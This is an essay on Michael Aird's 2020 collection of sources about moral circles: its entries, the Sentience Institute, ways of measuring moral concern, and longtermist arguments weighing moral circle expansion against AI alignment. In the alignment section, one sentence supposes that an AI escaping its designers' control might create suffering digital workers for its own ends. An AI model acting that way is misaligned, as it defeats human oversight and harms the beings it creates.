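# Michael Aird's Collection of Sources on Moral Circles and Their Expansion

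## What the collection is and what it lists

A moral circle is the set of beings that a person or a society treats as mattering morally for their own sake. Philosophers call a being that matters in this way a moral patient and say it has moral standing. Almost everyone now grants moral standing to other humans, at least in principle. People disagree about pigs, fish and insects, about people who will live centuries from now, and about computer programs that might one day have feelings. The historian W. E. H. Lecky introduced the idea of the circle in 1869 and the philosopher Peter Singer popularised it in 1981, according to Sentience Institute's *Our Perspective*. "Moral circle expansion" refers to both the widening of the circle and efforts to widen it.

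Michael Aird's *Collection of sources relevant to moral circles, moral boundaries, or their expansion* lists 26 works, most of them essays, talks and psychology papers. He posted it in May 2020 on the Effective Altruism Forum, the discussion site of a movement that tries to do as much good as it can with its resources. Many in the movement are longtermists, who think improving the very long-term future is a key moral priority. The width of the moral circle matters in practice to longtermists because the future could hold far more beings than the present, and many might not be human.

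Two more terms recur throughout the list. Sentience is the capacity for good and bad experiences. A digital mind is a mind that runs on a computer, such as a sentient AI or a simulated human brain. Writers use the second term loosely. For example, Pauketat (2026), in *2025 End of Year Summary*, applies it to digital systems that merely appear to reason, feel or act on their own, which would include chatbots whether or not they feel anything.

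### Aird and the Sentience Institute

When he wrote about moral circles in 2020, Aird worked for Convergence Analysis, a group that researched strategy for the long-term future. He then moved into AI policy, where he co-directed the Institute for AI Policy and Strategy until November 2023, according to IAPS's *Michael Aird*, and later became an associate director at a RAND centre on AI and security. He now leads AI grantmaking at the funder Longview Philanthropy, according to its staff page, Longview's *Michael Aird*. Longview's *US AI Policy Grantmaker*, a hiring notice with a June 2026 deadline, still names him as program director. Longview also credits its AI team with helping to start digital sentience as a field in 2025. Digital sentience is close to the subject he had catalogued five years before, though he may not have been responsible for that work.

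The Sentience Institute, a think tank, supplied more of the list than anyone else. *Introducing Sentience Institute* (Anthis and Anthis, 2017) announced it on 2 June 2017. Its founders, Kelly Anthis and Jacy Reese Anthis (listed by Aird as "Jacy Reese"), had both worked for Sentience Politics, a project of the Effective Altruism Foundation. That project split in two. One half kept the name and ran political initiatives in the German-speaking countries, and the other became the institute, with $60,000 from the foundation to last until December. The institute aimed to find out how to expand the moral circle most effectively and to get advocates to use the evidence. Its founders wanted a society that fully considers the interests of every sentient being, whatever its species or "substrate" (the material its mind runs on).

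The Sentience Institute began with farmed animals because its full mission was too large to tackle at once and the farmed animal movement already wanted strategic research. It planned randomised trials, literature reviews and case studies of older movements such as British anti-slavery. In late 2020, some months after Aird first posted his list, it made artificial sentience its second focus. In January 2026, Pauketat, a research fellow there, wrote that the institute's focus was digital minds, while a long-running survey on animals and food continued.

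One of Aird's entries is "Our Perspective", the institute's statement of its own views, which it has since rewritten. The June 2023 version puts digital minds first among the promising causes and says that most current work concerns them. A reader who follows Aird's link to learn what the institute thought in the spring of 2020 will find its later views instead.

### The entries

Aird sorted the works by where they came from. The first and longest part lists works from the effective altruism community and related communities, ten of them as main entries.

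Jacy Reese Anthis's 2018 essay "Why I prioritize moral circle expansion over artificial intelligence alignment" sets out a longtermist case for moral circle expansion. (AI alignment is the effort to make AI systems act as their designers intend.) Holden Karnofsky's "Radical Empathy", written in 2017 for the grantmaker Open Philanthropy, defends extending concern to beings that deserve it even when doing so seems strange. Two entries complicate the idea of a steadily growing circle. "The Narrowing Circle", by the pseudonymous writer Gwern, points to things that people once revered or protected and no longer do. "The moral circle is not a circle" (Slinsky, 2019) argues that widening concern means working on several separate dimensions of moral belief, and that "distance" from oneself is too simple a measure.

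The collection's Sentience Institute sources are "Our Perspective", a presentation by the institute's researcher Jamie Harris, and a presentation and another video by Anthis. Aird directs readers to a table ten minutes into Anthis's presentation. The other two main entries are Aird's own: a July 2020 post on how to picture moral circles, and "Extinction risk reduction and moral circle expansion: Speculating suspicious convergence".

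Seven of the ten main community entries come from Aird himself or from the institute and its co-founder. In 2020 few people in the movement wrote about moral circles as such, and most of those who did worked in one place and favoured expansion. Someone who reads only this part of the list will find the case for expansion made mainly by people who already worked on it professionally.

A second group, which Aird labelled "less relevant" or relevant only in a small section, has seven entries. Several concern how effective altruists choose problems to work on, including two by Michelle Hutchinson and one in which Kerry Vaughan proposed moral circle expansion as a way of finding "cause X", an important problem that the movement has overlooked. The group also includes Singer's 1997 essay "The Drowning Child and the Expanding Circle", Topher Hallquist's "Cosmopolitanism", and a long argument by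 Brauner and Grosse-Holz that reducing the risk of human extinction has positive expected value. Their paper is relevant to moral circles because the value of humanity's survival depends partly on how humans would treat other beings.

The seventh is another of Aird's own projects, "Crucial questions for longtermists", which he lists as in progress but has since posted. In a surviving draft, he asks how close influential people's moral circles will be to the right size "by default", how valuable the various kinds of moral advocacy are, and whether people can and will create sentient digital beings, perhaps by accident.

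The mass media section has one entry, Sigal Samuel's 2019 Vox article "Should animals, plants, and robots have the same rights as you?"

Six academic works follow as main entries. The oldest is *The Expanding Circle* (1981), in which Singer describes how altruism spread from family and tribe to nation and race, and argues that it should keep spreading until it includes every being whose welfare human actions can affect. The other five are psychology papers. Two are by Crimston and colleagues, who introduced "moral expansiveness" in 2016 as a measure of how far a person's concern extends. Laham studied how the framing of the question changes the size of the circle people draw. Graham and colleagues wrote about the forces that pull concern outward and inward, and Waytz and colleagues wrote about differences between liberals and conservatives. Under "less relevant", Aird listed Steven Pinker's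 history of declining violence, *The Better Angels of Our Nature*, and a paper by Caviola, Everett and Faber on the psychology of speciesism, which means giving a being less weight because of its species.

Aird warned that the psychology papers were "just a fairly random subset to get you started", from a field that seemed to him large and still growing. He gave no rule for choosing them, so a paper's absence doesn't indicate its quality, and the papers he listed can't be treated as representative of the evidence. He did not summarise findings, and his annotations only point to other pages, such as Aaron Gertler's summary of Gwern, or what Aird called "very unpolished" notes on the 2016 Crimston paper.

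Aird linked two related collections at the end of the list. One gathers evidence about what people outside the movement think of longtermism and related questions. The other, *Collection of sources relevant to the idea of "moral weight"*, covers how much different beings count, rather than whether they count at all. It lists only four works.

### Harris's reply and the missing debate

In a comment on the list, Jamie Harris said the only other directly related resources he could think of were his own presentation and some short pieces on the institute's website. He agreed that the academic psychology mattered. He also noted that the topic's boundaries depend on definitions, and that under a broad definition almost anything about animal advocacy, robot rights, future beings or distant strangers would qualify.

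Then he pointed to a wider literature on "moral advocacy" or "values spreading", of which moral circle expansion is one kind, and named three essays. In 2013, Brian Tomasik argued that spreading values is often more important than reducing extinction risk, and Paul Christiano replied to that line of thought with "Against moral advocacy". In 2017, Tobias Baumann set out arguments on both sides. Harris mentioned a fourth piece, "Should Longtermists Mostly Think About Animals?"

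Aird thanked him and wrote that he had added "the first few" to his lists. He included the institute's material, and the fourth piece, by Abraham Rowe, is in the moral weight collection. He did not add the three essays on moral advocacy, which readers can reach only through a comment linked at the bottom. Their omission is a real gap in the list as a guide to the subject. Christiano's essay is the most direct challenge to the whole project that anyone in the exchange mentioned, yet the list doesn't link to it directly, as it does to a newspaper-style article about the rights of plants.

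### Why Aird made such lists, and what became of this one

Aird had explained this habit two months earlier in *Suggestion*, which he posted under his Forum username (MichaelA, 2020). He urged others in the movement to publish summaries and collections. He wrote that useful ideas were scattered across conversations, blogs and podcasts, and that people used one term for several concepts or several terms for one concept. As a result, they redid existing work. Making a collection took him little extra effort because he was already taking notes on his reading. Moral circles fit this description well. The list's title uses both "moral circles" and "moral boundaries" to cover the relevant work, and psychologists had added "moral expansiveness".

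Aird was unsure whether lists of sources were worth making, since academic papers already have reference lists. But he reasoned that those lists rarely include blog posts or podcasts, which can be the best material on a neglected topic, and that people have to know a topic exists before they can look up papers on it. He later added that he had become more convinced such lists were worth making, citing upvotes as weak evidence. He would not have made one for a well-covered subject such as existential risk.

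Aird published nearly all his collections as "shortform" comments on his own Forum page, because most were little more than lists and did not feel substantial enough for full posts. This made them harder to find, since the Forum displayed such comments less prominently and its search results showed no snippet of their text. When a reader of the moral circles list wrote that they expected to link to his collections for years, Aird replied that most people who would find them mildly useful would probably never know they existed. He hoped that if the movement ever settled on one central wiki, someone could add the collections to it.

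The EA Forum did get a wiki. *Our plans for hosting an EA wiki on the Forum* announced that the site would turn its tags, which group posts by topic, into a full encyclopedia, building on work by Pablo Stafforini. Aird reports on the discussion page of the Forum's *Accidental harm* entry that he copied all of another of his lists, a shortform collection, into the entry as its further reading.

The wiki cites the moral circles list but has not absorbed it. EA Forum's *Moral circle expansion* entry lists it first under further reading, which is in alphabetical order, with the date 7 May 2020 and a note that it holds "many additional resources". The EA Forum revision history shows that the citation was already there in April 2021. The entry's text and further reading name six of the 26 works on the list: those by Anthis, Karnofsky, Laham, Slinsky and Vaughan, and Singer's book.

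Below that text, the page lists every Forum post with the tag, which now includes nearly all of the Forum material Aird had collected by hand. Aird had predicted this overlap. In a July 2020 update, he conceded that tags did part of the job of a collection, but pointed out that they could only label posts on the Forum itself. The wiki entry names only Laham's paper among the five main psychology papers, so its readers still have to go through Aird's list to find the Crimston, Graham and Waytz papers.

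The list still calls the piece on suspicious convergence "work in progress", but the same index shows that Aird published it on 4 August 2020. The title refers to a warning, familiar in the movement, that what is best for one goal is seldom also best for a quite different one, so a claim that it is should arouse suspicion. While acknowledging this warning, Aird speculated that work against extinction might also widen moral concern, and that work to widen moral concern might also help prevent extinction.

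### Where Aird's reasons are

The list contains no argument, and it includes no claim that moral circles ought to grow or that trying to make them grow is a good use of money. Aird gives his reasons in two later posts.

The first, Convergence Analysis' *Moral circles*, appeared on 24 July 2020. Aird thought a better understanding of moral circles would help effective altruists decide which beings to help, including groups they might be neglecting, and persuade others to do the same. He also thought it would help with problems such as AI safety that depend on knowing what people value. He explicitly took no position on how wide the circle should be, or on how important or tractable moral advocacy is.

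The second, *On the longtermist case for working on farmed animals* (Aird, 2021), appeared on 11 April 2021. Aird explained that some longtermists work on farmed animals now because concern for those animals might later extend to the very numerous beings of the far future, including digital minds. He found the argument plausible but considered all its premises speculative. He based the post on a document he had written around July 2020, and by the time he posted it he had become somewhat less confident that the question was important.

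## What a moral circle is and what it means for one to expand

Singer opened *The Expanding Circle* with a passage from Lecky, who wrote that human benevolence first extends only to the family, then to a class, a nation, a coalition of nations, all of humanity, and finally animals. Lecky wanted to explain why people of different periods judge the same event differently, such as gladiators killing each other for sport. The Stoic philosopher Hierocles had already described circles around a person in the second century, but he used them to rank duties and did not discuss how they might expand. Singer added an endpoint at which the circle includes every being whose welfare human actions can affect.

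Taken literally, the image of a moral circle has three doubtful implications: that every being is either inside or outside the circle, that one kind of distance decides which, and that the boundary moves outward over time.

### Degrees of concern

Many people care about cows but care more about humans. In his July 2020 post for Convergence Analysis, Aird gives three ways someone might justify this difference. First, one being may have a greater capacity for welfare than another, meaning that its life can go better or worse, as a cow's might compared with an ant's. Second, it may have higher moral status, so that the same amount of welfare counts for more. Third, it may be more certain to have moral standing. Aird imagines a person who is sure that human minds matter but gives digital minds only a 25% chance of mattering.

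He suggests in a footnote that the product of the three might deserve a name, "expected moral concern". He doesn't give an example, so the one below uses his 25% and invented numbers for the rest.

| Being | Capacity for welfare | Moral status | Probability of moral standing | Expected moral concern |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Human | 100 | 1 | 100% | 100 |
| Cow | 50 | 0.4 | 100% | 20 |
| Digital mind | 100 | 0.8 | 25% | 20 |

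The cow and the digital mind both score 20, but for different reasons. Proof that the digital mind has moral standing would raise its score to 80, and proof that it has none would cut it to zero, while the cow's score would stay at 20. A different moral theory would also separate their scores. Some people think equal interests always count equally, so moral status doesn't come in degrees. They would put a 1 in every row of the moral status column, which would give the cow 50 and the digital mind 25. A later Forum post, *The hidden complexity of "moral circles"* (2023), favours this approach. It holds that if a cow suffers less than a human from the same injury, the cow has a smaller interest in avoiding it, and no further discount applies. Aird took his definition of moral status from the philosopher Jason Schukraft, who discussed the idea of degrees without endorsing it.

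Aird also mentions multiplying probability distributions instead of single numbers, which can change the answer. Suppose that the digital mind, if it matters at all, is equally likely to be simple (capacity 50, status 0.6) or rich (capacity 150, status 1). The averages are still 100 and 0.8. Multiplying those averages gives 80, but averaging the two possible products, 30 and 150, gives 90, so expected moral concern is 22.5 instead of 20. Multiplying best guesses understates concern whenever higher capacity goes with higher status.

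Aird acknowledges that few people think in these terms. He draws degrees of moral concern as darker and lighter shades of green, which leaves out some of the detail in the arithmetic. In his example, a light ring around other animals can mean either that they certainly matter somewhat or that they might matter a lot. Someone who holds the second view has a reason to find out whether they do.

### More than one kind of distance

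The groups that a moral circle might expand to include are distant in different ways. A stranger abroad is far away in space, someone born in 2300 is far away in time, and a pig belongs to another species. Concern can grow in any one of these directions without growing in the others. The Forum user Grue_Slinky, whose 2019 post "The Moral Circle is not a Circle" Aird quotes at length, used to picture the circle as a single balloon with "me" at the centre, inflating past friends and compatriots until it reached foreigners, future people, animals and digital minds.

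Aird turned this into a graph. The horizontal axis is distance in time from now, and the vertical axis combines every other kind of distance or difference from oneself. He gave time its own axis because most discussions of moral circles outside effective altruism leave it out, which he considered a major oversight.

An animal advocate might care about all animals alive today but little about the future, while a longtermist might care about humans in every century but not about animals. On the graph, the advocate's boundary is tall and narrow and the longtermist's is low and wide. Neither contains the other, so it makes no sense to ask which is larger. Counting the beings inside each wouldn't settle it, because the longtermist's total would depend on how many people will ever live, which nobody knows and which has nothing to do with how caring the longtermist is. Both people would probably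 describe their own moral circle as unusually inclusive, though both circles exclude a sentient computer program running in 2300.

A boundary can also skip a group. Aird's imaginary animal advocate leaves out criminals while including beings on either side of them on the vertical axis. He suspects that such gaps appear because the graph is missing a dimension. The advocate also cares about how blameworthy a being is, so adding an axis for blame would remove the gap. Aird lists about twenty candidate dimensions, including intelligence, cuteness, physical size, whether people eat the animal, and whether they see it as a pest (locusts more so than bees).

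Describing a moral circle along multiple dimensions is a good way to record what someone cares about but a poor way to predict it, because with enough dimensions one can draw a boundary around any set of beings. The idea is informative only if a few dimensions account for most of what people care about, and Aird left it to psychologists to find out whether they do.

### What counts as expansion

In *Moral circle expansion*, Anthis and Paez (2021) define expansion without relying on the geometry of a circle. A community's moral circle has expanded since some earlier time if a number of entities that then received less than full moral consideration now receive more. They argue that expansion should be a priority, but their definition doesn't imply that expansion is good. Someone who thinks rivers can't have interests can agree that a country expands its moral circle when it starts to give rivers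 moral consideration, and still think the country is making a mistake.

The definition covers what Anthis and Paez call gross expansion, which counts gains and ignores losses. By this measure, a society that freed its slaves but began to torture its prisoners would have expanded its circle. Net expansion subtracts the losses, which requires deciding what to count. Anthis and Paez imagine a society that stops considering the 1,000 members of set A and starts considering sets B and C, which have 100 members each. Its circle has grown by one set but shrunk by 800 individuals. They prefer to count individuals because there's no neutral way to divide beings into sets. If B and C were treated as one set, for instance, the number of sets in the circle would stay the same.

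Counting individuals has its own problem, because insects vastly outnumber humans. Anthis and Paez cite an estimate of over a quintillion (a 1 with 18 zeros) tiny wild animals, compared with about 8 billion humans. By head count, a society that began to give insects slight consideration while enslaving half its own people would have expanded its circle enormously. Avoiding this result requires weighing how much consideration each being gains or loses, and perhaps how much each being matters, which brings back the disputes about capacity and status.

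Anthis and Paez also separate the circle people report from the circle their choices imply. They cite a survey in which about 87% of US adults agreed that farmed animals can feel pain and discomfort roughly as humans do. Yet around 99% of US farmed animals live on factory farms, and the share of Americans who call themselves vegetarian has stayed at 5–6% since 1999. (The survey question was about pain, so it doesn't quite show that 87% think farmed animals matter morally.)

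Choices can also mislead us about who is in someone's moral circle. *The hidden complexity of "moral circles"* gives the example of John, who is vegan only because he thinks cruelty to animals makes people cruel to each other, and Mary, who thinks animals matter but finds it too much effort to change what she eats. Their choices suggest that John's circle includes animals and Mary's doesn't, while their beliefs suggest the opposite.

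### Whether circles have expanded

Gwern argues in *The Narrowing Circle* that histories of moral progress leave out the groups that have lost moral concern and count only those that have gained it. Ancient Greek states took their gods' wishes seriously. In Herodotus, a messenger tells the authorities that he met the god Pan on the road and that Pan complained of neglect, and they act on the complaint. The dead also receive less concern than they once did. Bishop William of Wykeham founded New College, Oxford, in 1379 largely so that its members would pray for his soul, and provided for ten chaplains. The college now has one chaplain and prays for him twice a year. Gwern also includes sacred animals, fetuses and prisoners among the losses, and asks whether the circle has expanded or only shifted.

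Many of these cases depend on what people believe exists. Gwern quotes C. S. Lewis, who said that people who stop executing witches because they no longer believe in witches have made no moral advance. This reasoning rules out some supposed moral gains, but also some supposed losses, since people who stop sacrificing to Pan because they no longer believe in him have not become less caring. Wykeham is a harder case because he certainly existed, and whether anyone can wrong him now is a philosophical question. Prisoners also exist, and nobody doubts that they suffer. Gwern thinks modern American prisons may be no better than the measured torture of earlier states, but also describes judicial torture as coming and going over the centuries, which looks more like a cycle than a narrowing.

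Factory farming is the hardest case for the view that the moral circle expands steadily. Defenders of this view could reply that farmed animals were never inside the circle, so factory farming made their lives worse without any loss of concern. That may be right, but it would mean that the circle, judged by people's choices, has not yet reached the animals that humans affect most.

Gross expansion has certainly happened, sometimes at real cost. Anthis and Paez note that the British slave trade was highly profitable in the years before Parliament outlawed it in 1807, and they read the evidence as showing that moral concern did more than economics to end it. Net expansion across everything people have ever cared about is unproven. The narrower claim that concern for other humans has widened over the past few centuries would be easier to defend.

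### Measuring the circle

Early psychological studies used an in-or-out measure. In Laham's 2009 study, for example, participants either circled the entities that belonged in their moral circle or crossed out those that didn't. According to Faunalytics' *Circles Of Compassion*, a summary of later research, people are reluctant to exclude something they feel unsure about, so crossing out tends to leave a bigger circle.

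*Moral expansiveness* (Crimston, Bain and colleagues, 2016) introduces a graded measure, the Moral Expansiveness Scale. Participants place each of 30 entities in one of four zones, from an inner circle (3 points), where they feel a personal obligation, to outside the moral boundary (0 points). The entities fall into ten groups of three, so each group can score up to 9. In the first study, 117 Americans recruited online scored an average of 44 out of 90.

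| Group | Examples | Mean score (of 9) |
|---|---|---|
| Family and friends | partner, close friend | 8.90 |
| Ingroup | co-worker, fellow citizen | 6.40 |
| Revered people | soldier, charity worker | 5.39 |
| Stigmatised people | refugee | 5.35 |
| Outgroup | foreigner, member of opposing party | 4.52 |
| High-sentience animals | chimpanzee, cow | 3.85 |
| Environment | coral reef, old-growth forest | 3.53 |
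| Low-sentience animals | chicken, fish, bee | 2.64 |
| Plants | apple tree, rose bush | 2.52 |
| Villains | murderer, terrorist | 1.10 |

Villains ranked last, below rose bushes. Participants' answers thus give a real example of the skipped group Aird describes, since most placed murderers further out in their moral circles than plants, even though murderers are human.

The 30 answers were highly consistent with one another (Cronbach's alpha was .92, out of a maximum of 1). In his notes on the paper, Aird took this as a sign that moral boundaries behave almost as if they had one dimension. He seems to have conceded too much, because alpha rises with the number of questions. With 30 questions, an average correlation of about .28 between any two is enough to produce an alpha of .92.

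The correlations between groups fit several dimensions of moral concern much better than one. Concern for high-sentience animals was strongly correlated with concern for low-sentience animals (.81), as was concern for plants with concern for the environment (.78). But concern for human outgroups was barely correlated with concern for the environment (.15, not statistically significant) and only modestly with concern for low-sentience animals (.26).

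The scale does predict some other answers. In a later study, Crimston and colleagues asked 289 people to imagine that a dictator would spare a threatened group if they gave up their own lives, and to say how many members would have to be at risk before they would do it. The groups included prisoners, ants and redwood trees. People who scored higher on the scale were more willing to sacrifice themselves, but the scale explained only about 2% of the variation beyond what 17 other measures explained. Aird objected that most of the results are self-reports, and that someone might want to save a forest for the sake of the climate and the people who depend on it.

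The scale would also be hard to use for tracking expansion over time. The average score was 44 in the first study, 54 in the second and 45 in the third, though all three recruited participants from the same online marketplace. A ten-point rise between two surveys could therefore be due only to a difference in participants. None of the 30 entities is a future person or a digital mind, the beings longtermists most want to know about.

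*Ideological differences in the expanse of the moral circle* (2019) is best known for a pair of heat maps. Waytz, Iyer and colleagues showed 131 Americans sixteen rings, from immediate family out to "all things in existence", and asked them to click on the ring that best marked the extent of their moral circle. Liberals clicked further out than conservatives. In a separate task, the same people divided 100 "moral units" among the rings, and conservatives gave a larger share to humans (a correlation of .32).

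With a fixed budget, though, nobody can give more to animals without giving less to people, so the design rules out gross expansion without loss. When the researchers removed the limit in a study of 263 people, the correlation between conservatism and the human share fell to .14. Ideology wasn't significantly related to the total people gave, or to the amount they gave to humans or to nonhumans. So the finding is about how people divide their concern and doesn't show that liberals have more of it.

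Waytz and colleagues also gave each person a single score by multiplying the units in each ring by the ring's number and adding the results. Someone who gives half to immediate family (ring 1) and half to all people on all continents (ring 9) scores 500, the same as someone who gives everything to acquaintances (ring 5). The cross-national study *Older adults across the globe exhibit increased prosocial behavior but also greater in-group preferences* records only a single answer, from 1 to 16, for each person's moral circle. This is practical in a large survey, but it assumes the single line of distance that Grue_Slinky and Aird rejected.

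The broad ranking seems to hold outside the United States. In four studies of Chinese participants, *People Who Identify with All of Humanity Make Less of a Moral Distinction Between Close and Distant People* found that concern was highest for family and friends, followed by fellow citizens, foreigners and then murderers. The four-layer grouping fitted less well in one of the studies. Waytz and colleagues found their ideological pattern in Canada, Australia and Western Europe, with more variation in Eastern Europe. The measures are less dependable. *Awe promotes moral expansiveness via the small-self* (2023) reports an internal consistency of .76 for the short form of the *Moral expansiveness* measure in one sample and .58 in another.

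Aird had guessed that effective altruists like himself would fit the scale badly, because they would care more than the public about animals and less about the environment. *Mapping the moral architecture of effective and extraordinary altruism* (2025), the best test of his view, found that effective altruists showed more concern than a comparison group for animals and for every human group outside friends and family, but less for friends and family. It found no difference in concern for plants and natural environments. Aird was right about animals and wrong about the environment, but the results support his main point that effective altruists' moral circles differ in shape from other people's and are not just larger.

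### Whether to keep the word

*The hidden complexity of "moral circles"* therefore favours using the term less and instead describing what a given piece of work does for a given group. Besides choosing between attitudes and behaviour, anyone who uses the term has to decide whether concern comes in degrees, whether it must survive a conflict with one's own interests, and how to combine individuals' circles into a society's. A commenter on the post wanted to retire the term, arguing that advocates had turned a metaphor into a strategy before anyone had tested whether a moral circle can be measured consistently. The commenter preferred claims that could turn out false, such as that campaigning for fish does more than campaigning for dogs to change how people later treat shrimp.

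One reason to keep the term "moral circles" is convenience. Aird preferred "moral boundaries" but still put "moral circles" in his title because people already use it, and he noted that nobody expects a circle of friends to be round. There is also some evidence that the term describes a general tendency. Leaving aside villains and the family members whom nearly everyone puts first, every pair of groups in the first Crimston study had a positive correlation, though some were close to zero. That justifies a loose name for how widely someone's concern extends, but we still can't infer that a society that has come to care more about one group now cares more about any other.

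## Why expansion was argued to matter for the long-term future

In *On the longtermist case for working on farmed animals*, Aird reconstructed the argument from what he took to be roughly the Sentience Institute's view. It has four premises:

1. Most of the suffering and wellbeing that ever occurs may lie more than a hundred years away, in beings that humans by default might care little about, such as sentient AIs or wild animals on planets that humans have made habitable.
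2. If so, it could be extremely important to expand moral circles to include those beings.
3. It may also be urgent, because value lock-in (a point after which the values that steer the future become very hard to change) might come fairly soon.
4. If more people include farmed animals in their moral circles, or if factory farming ends, future decision-makers are more likely to include all sentient beings, or at least the very numerous ones.

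If all four hold, work for farmed animals could be both extremely important and urgent.

### Who the future might contain

Premise 1 makes claims about numbers and neglect. On numbers, Anthis and Paez cite an estimate that humans could reach a population of 10^38 if they spread through the Virgo Supercluster, the group of galaxies that includes our own. Simpler minds would need less energy, so the same resources could support more of them. O'Brien (2024), in the *Journal of Moral Philosophy*, points out that a human brain has about 86 billion neurons and a mouse brain about 70 million. If the difficulty of building a digital mind rises in proportion to its neuron count, one human-like mind is as hard to build as roughly 1,200 mouse-like ones, and someone who wanted to create as much pleasure as possible might well choose the mouse-like minds.

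The future could also contain very few animals. People might replace meat with something cheaper and settle other planets without taking livestock. O'Brien answers that longtermists count expected numbers, so even a small chance of a vast animal population adds a great deal to the total. Longtermists use the same reasoning to argue for protecting future humans, so it is hard for them to reject it here. Someone who distrusts arguments based on tiny probabilities of enormous populations can reject it in both cases.

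The evidence on neglect is much thinner. In *Why I Prioritize Moral Circle Expansion Over Reducing Extinction Risk*, which Aird lists under a slightly different title, Anthis (2018) put the chance that the moral circle never reaches all sentient beings at around 5–30%. He called this "a very intuitive estimate" that he wasn't prepared to justify. His example of a being people might overlook is a sophisticated asteroid-mining program with no face to show what it feels. He thought full inclusion was more likely than not, and he was pessimistic mostly because of how bad the unlikely outcomes would be.

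Anthis also thought the expected value of the far future was close to zero, which is a stronger claim than premise 1. He reasoned that powerful beings have always used weaker ones and might continue to, for labour, entertainment, experiments or threats against rivals. He also reasoned that punishment might motivate digital workers better than reward. He expected factory farming to disappear because it is inefficient, but worried about more efficient systems run with the same disregard for their victims. He guessed that a given amount of energy could produce more suffering than happiness.

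If the future is worth about zero, preventing human extinction looks much less valuable. The careers advice organisation 80,000 Hours had argued that survival is worth securing even if we are unsure how good the future will be, because later generations can study the question and decide. Anthis replied that keeping options open is good only if those generations will choose well, which is the point in dispute. He's right that this argument shouldn't persuade someone who expects them to choose badly, but his reply gives no reason to expect that they will.

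Others were more hopeful, including Brauner and Grosse-Holz in an essay Aird lists. In the Forum discussion of Anthis's essay, one commenter argued that accidental suffering matters little compared with what future people create on purpose, and that they are more likely to fill the universe with pleasure than with pain. Anthis conceded that if deliberate creation dominated that much, and if the most intense pleasure was as good as the most intense suffering was bad, he would probably consider the far future at least moderately good.

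A lot depends on how much happiness it takes to outweigh suffering. Anthis and Paez test this by asking whether to create a new world in which there is a 99% chance that everyone will live better than the happiest human ever has, and a 1% chance that everyone will live worse than the worst-off human ever has. If the bad lives are as bad as the good lives are good, the expected benefit of creating the world far outweighs the expected harm. The two are equal if the bad lives are 99 times as bad. Someone who thinks that 100 days of bliss couldn't make up for one day of torture should therefore refuse, and someone who would accept only if the risk fell to 0.1% is giving torture about a thousand times as much weight as bliss.

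Anthis and Paez add that people who find such weightings wrong should still allow that they might be mistaken. With invented numbers, a person who is 90% sure that the two are equal and 10% sure that torment counts a thousand times as much has an average weighting of about 101, and should also refuse. Many will distrust this method because it lets a view that the person thinks is probably false decide the matter. The 1% is also an assumption, so the case can show why a small risk of a terrible future might matter, but not that the risk is that high.

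Premise 1 doesn't depend on any of this. It is about who is likely to have most of the future's welfare, so someone who is optimistic about the total can accept it. The pessimism matters more when longtermists choose between improving the future and making sure there is one.

### The comparison with AI alignment

Premise 2 is easy to accept as worded, since almost anything that affects the far future "could be" extremely important. A donor needs to know whether expanding moral circles does more good than the alternatives. Anthis compared moral circle expansion with AI alignment on scale, tractability and neglectedness, the criteria effective altruists usually use. AI alignment is probably their most popular way to reduce extinction risk.

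Anthis found little difference in scale between preventing extinction and changing values. Suppose the best possible future is worth +1, the worst −1 and extinction 0. Preventing extinction can at most move the world from 0 to +1, while changing values could in principle move it from −1 to +1, which is twice as far. Anthis gave this factor of two little weight because effective altruists often compare causes that differ by a factor of ten or a thousand. The factor is two only if the worst future is as bad as the best is good, which he doubted. If torment counts 100 times as much as bliss, the range for changing values is 101 times as wide. But an AI that escapes its designers' control might also create suffering workers for its own ends. In that case, alignment could also prevent some of the worst outcomes, which would narrow the gap. A project's expected impact also depends on how much it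 changes the probabilities of these outcomes, which the range doesn't measure.

Anthis judged alignment slightly more tractable than moral circle expansion. He guessed that technical research is generally easier than changing people's attitudes, and called this the strongest argument against his own position. Alignment researchers also had a better record. They had published substantial technical work, while effective altruists had begun to work explicitly on moral circle expansion only in 2017, when his institute opened. He attributed much of that difference to money.

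He thought moral circle expansion did best on neglectedness, but that depends on what one counts. His own organisation was the only one he knew of in the movement that was explicitly committed to it, while at least half a dozen were committed to alignment. If farmed animal work is included, however, alignment was slightly more neglected. Animal Charity Evaluators and its top-rated charities had a combined budget of about $7.5 million in 2016, while the Centre for Effective Altruism estimated that all alignment work that year came to about $6.6 million. Anyone who treats farmed animal advocacy as the main way to expand the moral circle, as premise 4 does, should use the wider count.

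Those budget figures are now out of date. Anthis noted that alignment funding was growing faster, and he expected the gap to widen because people have a selfish interest in AI that does what they want but no such interest in the welfare of strange minds. He was right about the direction. The leading AI companies and several governments now employ their own alignment researchers, which strengthens his case that moral circle expansion is more neglected. This hiring has probably also made it easier to contribute to alignment. Anthis had already acknowledged that a talented alignment researcher could find a job, while the path for someone studying moral circles was far less clear.

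### Whether to try to change values at all

Paul Christiano, an AI researcher, had already objected to moral advocacy in general. Anthis and Paez summarise his 2013 essay as arguing mainly that people's values change as they reflect and that advocates of competing values may be playing a zero-sum game. Advocacy now adds little if reflection will bring future people to good values anyway, and if it won't, competing campaigns may only cancel each other out.

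Anthis doubted that reflection would lead as far as concern for every sentient being, and pointed out that Christiano hadn't addressed that outcome specifically. In the comments on his essay, one participant reported sharing the AI theorist Eliezer Yudkowsky's view of what consciousness is, and having thought about it in comparable depth, yet holding an almost opposite view of how many beings matter. Two people are a small sample, but their disagreement shows that long reflection from similar premises needn't bring agreement about the moral circle.

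On the zero-sum point, another commenter observed that Christians, libertarians and nationalists could all use the same lock-in argument to campaign to save the universe from sin, theft or disrespect for the flag. The commenter suggested that they would all do better to drop their campaigns and buy malaria nets. Anthis largely agreed that his cause competes with other values in a way that preventing extinction doesn't, but he argued that hardly anyone is attached to a small moral circle. When he raised the subject, nobody ever told him, "But I like to keep my moral circle small!" That may hold for including dogs and pigs, but he admitted in a footnote that people would resist including insects more, and simple computer programs more still. Those are closer to the beings that premise 1 is about.

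The writer Brian Tomasik saw the lack of agreement as a reason for advocacy. He argued that most people already want to prevent extinction, so one more person working on it adds little. If you value something that few others do, and the intuition behind it isn't hard to spread, you probably have more influence by spreading that value. This is a good argument for anyone who is sure of their values, but every group on the commenter's list could also use it.

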